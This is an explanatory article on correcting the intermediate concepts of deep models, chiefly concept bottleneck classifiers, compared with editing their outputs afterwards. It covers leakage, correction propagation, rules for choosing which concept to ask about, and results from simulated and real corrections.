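# Human corrections made inside a deep model's prediction, compared with editing its output afterwards

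## What it means to correct a model before it has finished

A deep learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a document, into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numerical settings learned from examples. Each layer passes intermediate results to the next. Most of these are long lists of numbers that nobody can read, but some systems produce intermediate results that a person can understand, such as a feature detected in a picture, the position of a point on an X-ray, the first half of a translated sentence, or a step of written reasoning. If such a result is wrong, a person can correct it and have the model recompute everything that follows. The more familiar alternative is to edit the output after the model has finished.

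In an *intervention*, a person changes an intermediate value or a partial output, and the model then recomputes the rest. In *post-hoc correction*, a person edits the finished output without the model recomputing anything.

Users can usually correct a deep model's output only after the model has finished. Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, gave the example of a program that summarises articles. A reader who dislikes the summary can rewrite it, but the model does not use the new wording, and if the summary is bad enough the reader has to start from scratch. Their own summariser exposes one intermediate decision, about which words of the article the summary may copy. When the reader deselects a sentence of the article, the model can no longer copy its words, so the next sentence it proposes has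 to copy from elsewhere in the article.

### Two stages and an invoice

Write x for the input, z for the intermediate value and y for the output. The prediction then has two stages:

z = g(x)

y = h(z)

Post-hoc correction leaves z alone and replaces y with whatever the person types. An intervention replaces z with a new value z′ and computes h(z′). Papers use different letters for this same structure. It is easiest to see in concept bottleneck models, which predict named features first and compute the answer from those features. In an example from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), the model misses a bird's striped chest, the user switches "striped chest" on, and h returns the right species.

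Where to cut a model into g and h is partly a matter of choice. A program that writes text one word at a time computes each word from the input and from all the words so far, so the beginning of the text can serve as z while h writes the rest. A language model's written reasoning can play the same part, if a person edits it before the model goes on to its answer. Sometimes z is a set of possibilities and not a single value. In the summariser that Gehrmann and colleagues built, the probability of the next word is

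p(next word | text so far, x) = Σ p(next word | text so far, x, z) × p(z | text so far, x)

where the sum runs over every possible choice of words to copy. Left to itself, the model weighs all those choices by their probability. A reader who deselects a sentence sets the probability of copying its words to zero, and the sum runs over what remains.

Suppose an invoice lists 12 boxes of 8 items each, at £3 an item, less a 10% discount. A model that fills in a record from the invoice misreads the 12 as 17 but makes no other mistakes.

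| | Model's record | After overwriting the total | After correcting the box count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 17 | 17 | 12 |
| Items | 136 | 136 | 96 |
| Subtotal | £408.00 | £408.00 | £288.00 |
| Total | £367.20 | £259.20 | £259.20 |

Both repairs take one edit and give the right total. But overwriting the total leaves the record inconsistent, and a warehouse using the record for its stock figures would still expect 40 items that nobody sent. The person also had to calculate the £259.20 themselves. Correcting the whole record by hand would take four edits.

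Post-hoc correction is still better for some errors. If the model had read the 12 correctly but then applied the discount twice, reporting £233.28, the error would be in h. Changing the box count could correct the total only by making the count false, so it would be better to overwrite the total.

*Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a real chain of this kind. The model outlines anatomical regions in an ultrasound image, scores properties of those regions and classifies the image from the scores. In one image it failed to recognise the fossa posterior, a region at the back of the skull, and classified the image wrongly. When experts corrected the outline, the quality score for that region rose from 0.02 to 0.92 and the classification became correct. Changing the score directly also fixed the classification, but bypassed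 the outline. The researchers chose this image as an example of success, so it shows how the correction works but not how often it succeeds.

Two related practices are easy to confuse with interventions. The first, retraining on corrections, changes the model's settings and therefore its answers to every later input. In *But that's not why* (2022), for example, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues used about 350 simulated clicks to train a bird classifier not to rely on image patches that showed no bird. The second, automatically changing a network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), involves no person. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that predicts when a language model is about to fail and adjusts its computation only then.

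### What an intervention needs in order to work

A helpful intervention requires an expert who understands the intermediate value and can modify it, according to Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods for finding human-readable features inside networks. Where the expert edits the value of a named feature, Schwalbe adds, that value must also directly influence the model's later steps. Experiments with such systems suggest further requirements, which gives six in all:

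- the person can read the intermediate value
- the person can change it
- the person changes it correctly
- later steps depend on it
- related values follow
- what was already right stays right

Gehrmann and colleagues warn that each additional readable, editable value makes a model harder to train, may lower its performance and may overwhelm the user. They used only one in their summariser. They also point out that a method relying on human oversight is poorly suited to processing data in bulk.

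Accuracy matters more when a person corrects a model during prediction than when they edit its output afterwards, because recomputation spreads their mistakes as readily as their corrections. Someone who types 21 instead of 12 on the invoice gets 168 items and a total of £453.60, which is further from the truth than the model's own answer. The same slip in a finished field would have affected only that field. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) demonstrates this with animal photographs. The researchers edited features inside a network to change a wrong answer of "otter" to the correct "grizzly bear", and used the same procedure to change a correct "grizzly bear" to "polar bear".

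A prediction may not depend on the feature a user corrects, and this can go unnoticed. If the invoice model copies its total from a figure printed at the foot of the page and only displays the box count alongside, correcting the count won't change the total. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) examines classifiers in which information can bypass the named features in this way. Classifiers with less bypassing improved more when the researchers set features to correct values, and got worse by more when they set them to incorrect ones. Careless corrections can therefore do more harm in the models that benefit most from good ones.

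In the invoice, the item count is computed from the box count, so recomputing h after correcting the box count also updates the item count. But z often contains several values, and correcting one doesn't change the others unless the model connects them. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that in earlier feature-based classifiers, correcting one feature left closely correlated features wrong, and proposes a model that updates them together.

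Form filling is an older and very clear example. Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive Information Extraction with Constrained Conditional Random Fields*, built a program that takes contact details from emails and web pages and sorts them into fields. If it swaps the two halves of the name Charles Stanley, the user of an ordinary form has to make two corrections. In theirs, the user puts "Stanley" in the first-name field and the program moves "Charles" to the last-name field. It can do this because its statistical model, a conditional random field, scores whole sequences of labels rather than each word alone. A correction sets some of the labels, and the program then searches for the best sequence that agrees with them. The researchers call this correction propagation. On records with errors in at least two fields, one correction raised accuracy on the words the user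 hadn't touched from 79.5% to 84.3%, which is 23% fewer errors.

That figure is a net gain, so it doesn't show how many correct labels the new search disturbed. Recomputation can change anything after the correction, including parts that were already right. The risk is greater for accurate models, which have more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair. Suppose a model gets 900 cases right out of 1,000, and an intervention applied to all of them repairs 40% of the wrong answers but breaks 3% of the right ones. It repairs 40 cases and breaks 27. The strength of the change matters too. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested raising the values of features known to be present in an image, and a mild increase gave the best balance between fixing wrong predictions and preserving correct ones.

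### Counting the cost

An intervention beats correcting the output afterwards if the editing it saves outweighs the new errors it introduces, the wait while the model recomputes, and the rechecking of output the person had already read. Few experiments measure all of these.

Kristjansson and colleagues came close to a direct comparison on the first item. They counted the user actions needed to get a contact record completely right. Typing everything by hand took 6.31 actions on average. Letting the program fill in the form and then correcting its errors one by one, which is post-hoc correction, took 0.73. Propagation after the first correction reduced this to 0.63. That saves about one action for every ten records, far less than the saving from having the program fill in the form at all. One reason must be that propagation can't help when a record has only one error. The count also excludes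 the time users spend scanning the record for mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge.

Scanning for errors may well take more effort than correcting them. A follow-up paper, *Corrective Feedback and Persistent Learning for Information Extraction* (Culotta, Kristjansson and colleagues, 2006), compared ways of choosing which wrong field the user should correct first. On a scale from zero for the worst choice to 100% for the best attainable propagation, choosing the field that carries the most information about the others scored 87.5%, and choosing the field in which the program had least confidence scored 53.6%. But the comparison assumes that the program can already identify the wrong fields. In real use, the most informative field is often already correct, so the user spends effort confirming it. Low confidence is a better guide to where the errors are. The field with the lowest confidence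 was wrong in 226 of the 276 records that contained an error.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the work saved when a model handles the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to people. The work saved is the share of cases the model handles, minus the average share of intermediate features that a person has to check per case. In the paper's example, a model that must meet a fixed accuracy target handles 20% of cases alone, and 40% once people verify the features it is unsure about. If people had to verify 10% of the features on average, the work saved would be 30%. The formula weights every check equally by default, though it allows other weights, and it does not account for waiting time.

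How much users must recheck after a correction depends on the interface's design as well as on the model. Someone who has approved nine lines of a summary does not want a correction to the tenth to rewrite them. Gehrmann and colleagues let their model generate new text only when the user presses a button, because unrequested changes could confuse people.

### Corrections without people

Most of the experiments behind such figures involve no users. They use *simulated corrections*, in which the researcher takes a dataset that already contains the correct intermediate values, replaces some of the model's values with those, and recomputes the prediction. Researchers do this because studies with people are slow and hard to repeat. When each correction depends on the model's previous output, a study with people would also need new human input for every model and every round.

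Researchers have measured how real people differ from simulated users, who spot the error, know the right value and never tire. In interactive segmentation, a person clicks on a picture to help a model outline an object, and the standard simulation places each click at the centre of the largest remaining error. For *RClicks* (2024), Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues collected 475,544 clicks from real users and found that people often click elsewhere. They also tested existing models on clicks resembling real ones and concluded that the standard simulation may overestimate how well the models perform in use.

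Simulations can also get the timing of corrections wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) studies robots that learn from people who take over the controls during training. People stepped in when the robot's progress seemed slow to them, and their corrections were suboptimal. Both findings contradict assumptions in earlier simulations, so a method tuned on those simulations may not suit the people who later use it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that the original evidence for correcting features in concept bottleneck models also came from simulation, with features automatically replaced by their true values and no human evaluation.

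Results from simulated corrections are therefore best read as a rough upper bound on what an intervention could achieve, since they assume a corrector who makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. The bound is not strict, because even a perfect corrector can make a prediction worse. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the paper that introduced these classifiers, reports one model whose error rose slightly when the researchers replaced its predicted features with the true ones.

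## Correcting the named features a classifier relies on

Researchers call the named features in a concept bottleneck model *concepts*. Early versions of these models recognised faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In 2020 Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on two tasks.

The bird task uses CUB, a public dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species. The model identifies the species using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as particular wing colours and beak shapes. In the medical task, the model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists also assess when they grade a knee.

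The first stage of these models is the *concept encoder*, g, which outputs the predicted concepts ĉ = g(x). The second is the *label predictor*, h. The encoder is an existing image network with one layer resized to have one unit per concept. The label predictor is much smaller, with a single layer of weights for the birds and three layers for the knees.

### Three ways of training

Training adjusts a network's settings to minimize a *loss*, a measure of its errors. Here L_C measures the error in the concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the answer. Each training image x comes with its true concepts c and true answer y, and the sums run over all the images.

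| Training | Loss for the encoder g | Loss for the label predictor h |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(h(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_C(g(x), c) | Σ L_Y(h(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same loss, minimised together with g |

In independent training, h learns only from true concepts, but in use it receives the encoder's imperfect predictions. Sequential training lets h adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes. Joint training also lets errors in the answer change the encoder's concept predictions. Here λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows large, it approaches sequential training. A small λ can improve accuracy, but it also allows leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information about the answer.

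### One correction, step by step

Suppose a model tells species A from species B using three concepts. Its label predictor is linear, so it multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds the results. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for species A | Weight for species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| White throat | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
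| Yellow eyebrow | 0.9 | −1 | 2 |

The two scores are:

A: (0.2 × 3) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = 0.3

B: (0.2 × −1) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.9 × 2) = 2.2

The model converts scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives species A 13% and species B 87%. A user looks at the photograph, sees a striped chest and sets that value to 1. Only h runs again:

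A: (1 × 3) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.9 × −1) = 2.7

B: (1 × −1) + (0.6 × 1) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.4

Species A now has 79%, and the answer flips. The other two concepts keep their old values.

A user who recognised species A could have overwritten the label instead, which also takes one edit. Intervening is worthwhile when the features are easier to recognise than the answer, as they are for someone who can see stripes but can't identify sparrows. Koh and colleagues list this among the settings where correcting concepts should be most useful.

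Their sequential and joint bird models need an extra step because h takes the encoder's raw scores as input, before they are converted to values between 0 and 1, and no particular raw score means "present". The researchers set a concept to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data for "present" and to the 5th percentile for "absent".

### Accuracy before and after correction

Without corrections, the concept models made more mistakes on birds than an ordinary network did, but their average error on knees was slightly smaller. The knee results use root mean squared error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

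| Model | Birds given the wrong species | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

A network that predicted the concepts alongside the species, without computing one from the other, had the lowest error rate on birds, 16.2%, but correcting its concepts would not change the species it predicted.

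The researchers then simulated corrections. For the knee X-rays, they fixed the order of corrections beforehand, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on a separate set. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, although its error had been slightly higher than the other two models' before any corrections. Its label predictor had learned from true concepts, so it worked best with them. The sequential and joint predictors had learned from the encoder's output, so corrected values were less like their training data.

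On the bird task, the researchers corrected concepts in groups, since one answer about wing colour settles every wing-colour concept. They chose the groups at random, and accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several. Independently trained models again benefited most. The joint model may have benefited less partly because of the percentile settings. A version whose label predictor took probabilities as input instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the raw-score version.

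The form of the label predictor also affected how much corrections helped. When the researchers replaced the three-layer knee predictor with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even though accuracy before any corrections was similar. They could not explain why.

In the knee X-ray experiment, most of the concept values came from a single radiologist, while two radiologists read each X-ray for the grade and a third reviewed certain disagreements. Koh and colleagues therefore suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though they say that showing this would need careful studies with people. Bogani and colleagues ran such studies on emails and birds and found benefits only under certain conditions.

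### Choosing which concept to ask about

At the 2020 concept error rate of 3.4%, a typical bird photograph has about four wrong concepts out of 112. Someone who checks concepts at random will mostly confirm values that were already right. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared rules for choosing better. Three of them select three different concepts in the sparrow example:

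| Rule | What it looks for | First choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | the predicted value closest to 0.5 | White throat |
| Most influential now | the largest predicted value times the size of its weights | Yellow eyebrow |
| Largest expected change | the concept whose true value would, on average, move the answer most | Striped chest |

Asking about the throat would not help distinguish the two species, because the classifier gives it the same weight for both. Choosing the feature that contributes most to the current answer would select the eyebrow, whose predicted value is already nearly correct. This rule also multiplies each feature's weight by its predicted value, so it gives a low score to any feature the encoder has failed to detect, including the striped chest.

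The expected-change rule tries both possible answers for each concept. Its score is

(1 − ĉ) × D(absent) + ĉ × D(present)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new species probabilities would be from the current ones. The chest scores 0.24, the eyebrow 0.09 and the throat zero. The model gives the chest only a 20% chance of having stripes, but if it does have them the answer changes completely.

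Shin and colleagues found that even the simple uncertainty rule did far better than random choice on the real bird data. Halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. After 20 corrections, random choice had reduced the error by less than 4 percentage points, while the uncertainty rule had reduced it by more than 16. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, the expected-change rule did best, but its lead over random choice was smaller.

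Correcting the concepts with the largest errors first worked very well on every dataset. A computer can't follow this rule in practice because it would need to know the true values. A person can come closer to following it by checking the predicted concepts against the photograph, but has to look through the whole list first.

The expected-change rule also takes more computation. For 112 concepts it needs 226 runs of the label predictor, while random choice needs one. If corrections cost very little compared with computation, random choice could be better value. Shin and colleagues consider that unlikely, since an expert's time normally costs much more than running a small network.

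Questions also differ in how much human effort they take. A person can see at a glance whether a bird has a crest, but may take longer to judge its size from a photograph. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes a rule called CooP that chooses which concept to ask about by weighing how uncertain the concept is, how much it influences the label, and how much effort the question takes. A slightly less informative question can therefore come first if it is much easier to answer.

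When Shin and colleagues asked about whole groups of concepts, halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups if the uncertainty rule chose them and 11 if they were chosen at random. Correcting a group helped less than correcting the same number of values from different groups, probably because related values repeat much of the same information. But asking by group may still save time if a person can settle a whole group with one answer. With a fixed total of corrections, giving more to difficult photographs worked better than giving every photograph the same number.

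### Concept labels that belong to the species

One weakness of the bird results is that every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, whereas two knees with the same grade can have different ones. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled the features in each photograph, and one worker would call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every crow. They also dropped features that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which reduced the list from 312 to 112.

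A simulated correction on CUB therefore copies a value from the species' list, whatever the individual bird looks like, and so gives the model information about the correct species. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), each species has its own concept profile, so the full profile is enough to identify the species. In principle, eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers can separate 200 species, since they have 256 possible combinations.

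Most photographs of the black tern show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. For those birds, Shin and colleagues found that a correction reduces the error only if it changes the underparts to black, which is false for the bird in the picture. A user who truthfully entered "white" could push the model towards the wrong species.

Features hidden from view cause another problem. If a wing isn't visible, the species' list still gives its colour. Koh and colleagues didn't want to give the model information that nobody could get from the photograph, so they set the corrected values of invisible features to zero, which also means "absent". Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs where the model had predicted every feature correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The species error rose with each correction and ended more than seven times as high as it started.

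In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species labels matched the crowdworkers' original labels for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Counting only the labels that workers were most sure of raised this to only 84%. Many models predict the species labels with about 95% accuracy, which Saralajew and colleagues think is possible only if the models infer typical features from the species. A model that recognises the species can infer all 112 concepts from it without examining any of them in the photograph.

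Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original labels for the same 112 concepts, without the photographs. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas the error fell to zero when Shin and colleagues corrected every concept using the species labels. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the crowdworkers made mistakes and a photograph can show more than yes-or-no labels record, and Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions. Still, the gap is so large that corrections based on what each photograph shows would probably help much less than the published bird curves suggest.

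Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because they had assumed that experts never misidentify a feature and that all birds of a species have the same features. People making corrections are also often unsure. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) collected bird labels in which people could give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and found that uncertainty in the corrections greatly affected how well they worked.

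### Intervention curves in 2026

The 2020 and 2023 scores are now mostly of historical interest. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary network trained only to name the species reaches 91.9% accuracy on CUB, while the concept models reach 64% to 78% without corrections. Models with correctable concepts are therefore still about 14 to 28 points less accurate before anyone corrects them.

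Galliamov and colleagues tried to make corrections more reliable by changing the training. Their method tries to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. X is the image, Z the network's internal representation of it, C the concepts and Y the species. The last term penalises concepts for carrying details of the image, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep what the concepts reveal about the species and remove the rest.

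They then corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts and plotted accuracy against the number of groups corrected. They report that accuracy rose steadily for models trained with the penalty. Jointly trained models without the penalty, whose label predictors take graded values as input, got worse partway through, then recovered. "Hard" models, which pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept, started low and improved slowly, but reached high accuracy once most groups were correct. Accuracy on birds, averaged over the whole curve, was 54.4% for an ordinary jointly trained model and 65.6% with the better of two versions of the penalty.

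These averages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The penalised model starts at 72.7% without corrections, and a curve that only rises from there can't average 65.6%. The comparison supports the claim that the penalty helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Park (2026) reports a clearer and much steeper curve in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*. The simulated user always corrects the most uncertain concept first.

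| Model | Bird accuracy with no corrections | After five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hard model, concepts unconnected | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic model, concepts connected | 67.7% or 69.9%, depending on the version | 87.5% |
| Latent class model, concepts connected | 72.4% | 96.9% |

The models differ mainly in how one correction affects the other concepts. In the hard model, the other concepts stay the same. The latent class model learns typical feature combinations, such as "black wings and a black body", and estimates how likely each one is for a given photograph. A correction raises the probability of the combinations that match it, and the model then recalculates every other concept.

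Suppose a photograph has a 40% chance of matching a streaky combination of features, in which 90% of birds have a striped chest and 80% have a striped back. Otherwise it matches a plain combination, where the figures are 10% and 20%. The chance of a striped back is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. If the user confirms a striped chest, the chance of the streaky combination rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 86%. The chance of a striped back therefore rises to 71%, even though the user wasn't asked about the back.

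The stochastic model connects concepts through estimated correlations between their raw scores, so correcting one score also shifts the others. Park found that it can shift them too far. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small everyday images, the first few corrections lowered the stochastic model's accuracy, while the latent class model improved steadily.

With five corrections, the latent class model exceeds the 91.9% that Galliamov and colleagues report for an ordinary network, while the hard model remains well below it. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different image networks, but it shows that a user may have to make several corrections per photograph before a concept model matches a classifier that needs none.

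Park also uses the species-level bird labels, which may explain part of the steep rise. In the CIFAR experiments, an image-and-text model supplied the concept labels, and corrections helped less. On CIFAR-100, the latent class model started at 40.0% and averaged only 51.0% over the series of corrections. The concept labels in these experiments contain errors, so the smaller gain doesn't isolate the effect of labelling by species.

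Synthetic images avoid both labelling problems, because their makers decide which features each image contains. In one test on Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark of robot pictures, a standard concept bottleneck model was 83.9% accurate before any corrections. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy to 95.2% with a perfect corrector, 89.8% with a less reliable one (called "expert" in the benchmark), and only 84.7% with a language model.

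## Why a correct change to a feature can fail to help

Correcting a concept to its true value can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish species A from species B, and both have red wings. Its encoder should output a value near 1 for "red wings" for both species. But because the encoder is trained jointly with the label predictor, it also learns to output slightly different values that help distinguish the species, such as 0.6 for photographs of A and 0.9 for photographs of B. The label predictor outputs "B" when the value is above 0.75 and "A" when it is below. If a user corrects 0.6 to 1 for a photograph of A, the prediction changes from "A" to "B".

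| | Predicted value for "red wings" | Answer | Answer after setting the value to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of A | 0.6 | A (right) | B (wrong) |
| Photograph of B | 0.9 | B (right) | B (right) |

Both corrections are true, but the model now gets every photograph of A wrong. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 carried information about the species that the words "red wings" don't express (this is called leakage), and the corrections erased it. The user can't fix this with a truthful value, because 0.6, the value that gives the right answer, doesn't describe anything in the photograph.

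### Re-entering the model's own answers

In this example, the correction agrees with the model's prediction. A value of 0.6 already means that red wings are more likely present than absent, so rounding it up to 1 removes only the leaked part. Skirzyński and colleagues used this idea in a test of their robot classifiers. They overwrote concept values twice, once with the true answers and once with the model's own answers rounded to "present" or "absent". The second change adds no new information, so any drop in accuracy after it must come from the overwriting itself.

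A standard concept model trained on accurate concept labels lost nothing when its own concept answers were re-entered, and gained 25.4 percentage points when the true ones were entered instead. These figures cover only the robots whose concepts were changed. A version whose concept labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, lost 11.3 points with its own answers and 14.7 with the true ones. Most of the harm therefore came from overwriting the values at all, even with the model's own answers.

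The same problem appears with real photographs. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven features labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised a standard model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model with automatic labels fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image. On 25 species from CUB, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automatic labels from 84.8% to 44.5%, though that result comes from a single training run. Automatic labels make concept models much cheaper to build, but anyone who uses them should run the re-entry test before inviting users to correct the model's concepts.

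Correcting more concepts can do more harm, because each correction erases another leaked value. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, plotted the error of several kinds of concept model against the share of concepts corrected. Correcting several concepts can raise the error of plain models, which they attribute to leakage. On a set of animal photographs where little information had leaked, all the models responded to corrections about equally well.

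They argue that the usual training loss permits leakage by design. It requires each concept's value to reveal whether the concept is present, but doesn't forbid the value from revealing anything else. In the extreme case, a single value could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the requirement. Their remedy adds a penalty for each concept:

total loss = L_Y + β L_C + γ Σ (z_k − t_k)²

Here z_k is the encoder's raw score for concept k, and the target t_k is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. The weight γ controls how strict the penalty is. For red wings, the penalty pulls the scores for A and B towards 3, which is also the value that a correction sets. Corrections produced the largest gains in the experiments when γ was low or medium.

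### Why some leakage may be worth keeping

Some work defends leakage, including the 2026 position paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. One good reason to tolerate leakage is that few concept lists are complete. For instance, a radiologist's list of findings may leave out something visible in the X-ray that matters to the diagnosis, and a model without leakage cannot use it.

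Almudévar and colleagues tested an extreme case using MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, in which models had to name each object's shape from concepts that reveal very little about it. A plain concept model was right 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 24.9% with the strictest penalty against leakage. Nearly all of the plain model's accuracy must therefore have come from information outside the named concepts, and correcting those concepts made little difference to its answers. The penalized model is not much use to someone who wants to correct it either.

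The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the concepts are informative. On CUB, the plain model scored 77.6%, the mildest penalty gave 78.3% and the strictest 73.5%. Some of the leaked information is also useless for the task. In Shapes3D, another set of simple pictures, the concept values of a plain model carried information about the viewing angle, which can be removed without losing accuracy.

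Missing concepts also limit what a perfect corrector can do. The robots in Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark belong to two invented types, Glorps and Drents, and pointy feet count towards being a Glorp. In one version, the concept list includes the six specific foot shapes in the training pictures but has no general concept for pointy feet. But 40% of the test robots have feet of some other shape, so a truthful user must answer "no" to all six concepts and cannot record that the feet are pointy. With every concept correct, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list had a single concept for pointy feet instead, the figures were 91% and 93%.

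A model that passes extra information from the image to its label predictor could in principle make up for a missing concept. *Concept embedding models* pass this information by replacing each concept's single value with a list of numbers, called an embedding. On the incomplete concept list, one such model scored 85.8% without corrections and 88.0% after up to one perfect correction per robot, compared with 77.6% and 83.5% for the standard model. The extra information, or leakage, helped but didn't fully replace the missing concept. The embeddings encoded whether unfamiliar feet were pointy, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use. Even with perfect corrections, the model did no better than an ordinary network, at 88%.

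Leakage is easiest to justify in a model that people will seldom correct. If people use a concept model so that they can correct it, it is better to keep the extra information out of the named concepts. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, storing whatever the concepts leave out in a separate value. A user could then correct "red wings" without changing that value.

### Passing a correction on to related concepts

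Even without leakage, a correction may do little if related concepts stay wrong. The model in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* passes corrections on by scoring whole combinations of image, concepts and answer. The score is an *energy*, and a lower energy means a better match:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

A neural network computes each term, and λ_c and λ_g are weights. The first term measures how well the image matches the species, and the second measures how well it matches each concept separately. Only the third scores all the concepts together, so it can learn that yellow breasts and yellow bellies tend to occur in the same species.

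When a user corrects concept k, the model needs the probability of the remaining concepts, c₋ₖ, given the image and the corrected value. The energies determine it:

p(c₋ₖ | x, cₖ) = Σ_y exp(−E(x, c, y)) / Σ_c′ Σ_y exp(−E(x, c′, y))

The top line adds up the weight of one combination of concepts over all species. The bottom line adds up the same weights for every combination c′ that includes the corrected value, which leaves out combinations that contradict the user's correction.

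Suppose the two concepts are a yellow belly and a yellow breast, and the weights are 37 for a bird with neither, 8 for the belly alone, 5 for the breast alone and 22 for both. Before any correction, the chance of a yellow belly is (8 + 22) / 72, or 42%. Once the user confirms a yellow breast, only the last two combinations remain, and the chance rises to 22 / 27, or 81%.

The 112 bird concepts have more than 10³³ combinations, far too many to add up. To make a prediction, the model therefore treats each concept as a value between 0 and 1, adjusts the values step by step to lower the energy, and rounds the result.

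Propagation relies on the usual pattern, so it can go wrong in unusual cases. If the bird has a yellow breast but a white belly, the same calculation pushes a correct belly value towards an error, which the user must also correct. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which link concepts through estimated correlations, carry the same risk, as Park's results on everyday images showed. They have one protection against leakage: they convert each concept to "present" or "absent" before the label predictor uses it. Almudévar and colleagues found that this made corrections more effective than in plain models, but lowered accuracy before corrections from 73.8% to 62.3% on CIFAR-10.

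### One correction in four kinds of model

The robot benchmark lets researchers give the same correction to different models and find out why some fail to respond. The large gain reported earlier, from 83.9% to 95.2%, comes from a version of the task in which one type of robot is rare. A robot is a Drent only if it has an open mouth, flat feet and knees, which is true of one robot in eight. Answering "Glorp" every time would therefore score 87.5%, which is higher than the standard model's score before correction.

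| Model | No corrections | Up to one perfect correction | Up to one "expert" correction | All concepts corrected perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| Concept embedding | 86.4% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 91.6% |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 86.9% | 83.4% | 82.8% | 93.7% |

The "expert" in the table is a simulated corrector, not a person, and it gives the right value 80% of the time for every concept. With its corrections, the standard model did only slightly better than the constant guess, losing about half of the gain from perfect corrections.

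ProbCBM didn't respond to the first correction because the correction barely changed the label predictor's input. The model represents each concept as a region of possible values instead of a single number. When a user corrects a concept, the model swaps in a stored list of numbers that stands for "present" or "absent". It learns those two lists by matching them to its own concept detector. Two of the three features that decide a robot's type are hard to make out in the small pictures, and the detector does no better than chance on them. The "present" and "absent" lists for those features are therefore almost identical, and the model still predicts "Glorp" after the swap, which explains the three identical scores of 87.5%.

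Human corrections are most useful on features that the detector can't recognise, but ProbCBM can't use corrections to those features. The standard model doesn't have this problem, because its label predictor learned from true concept values.

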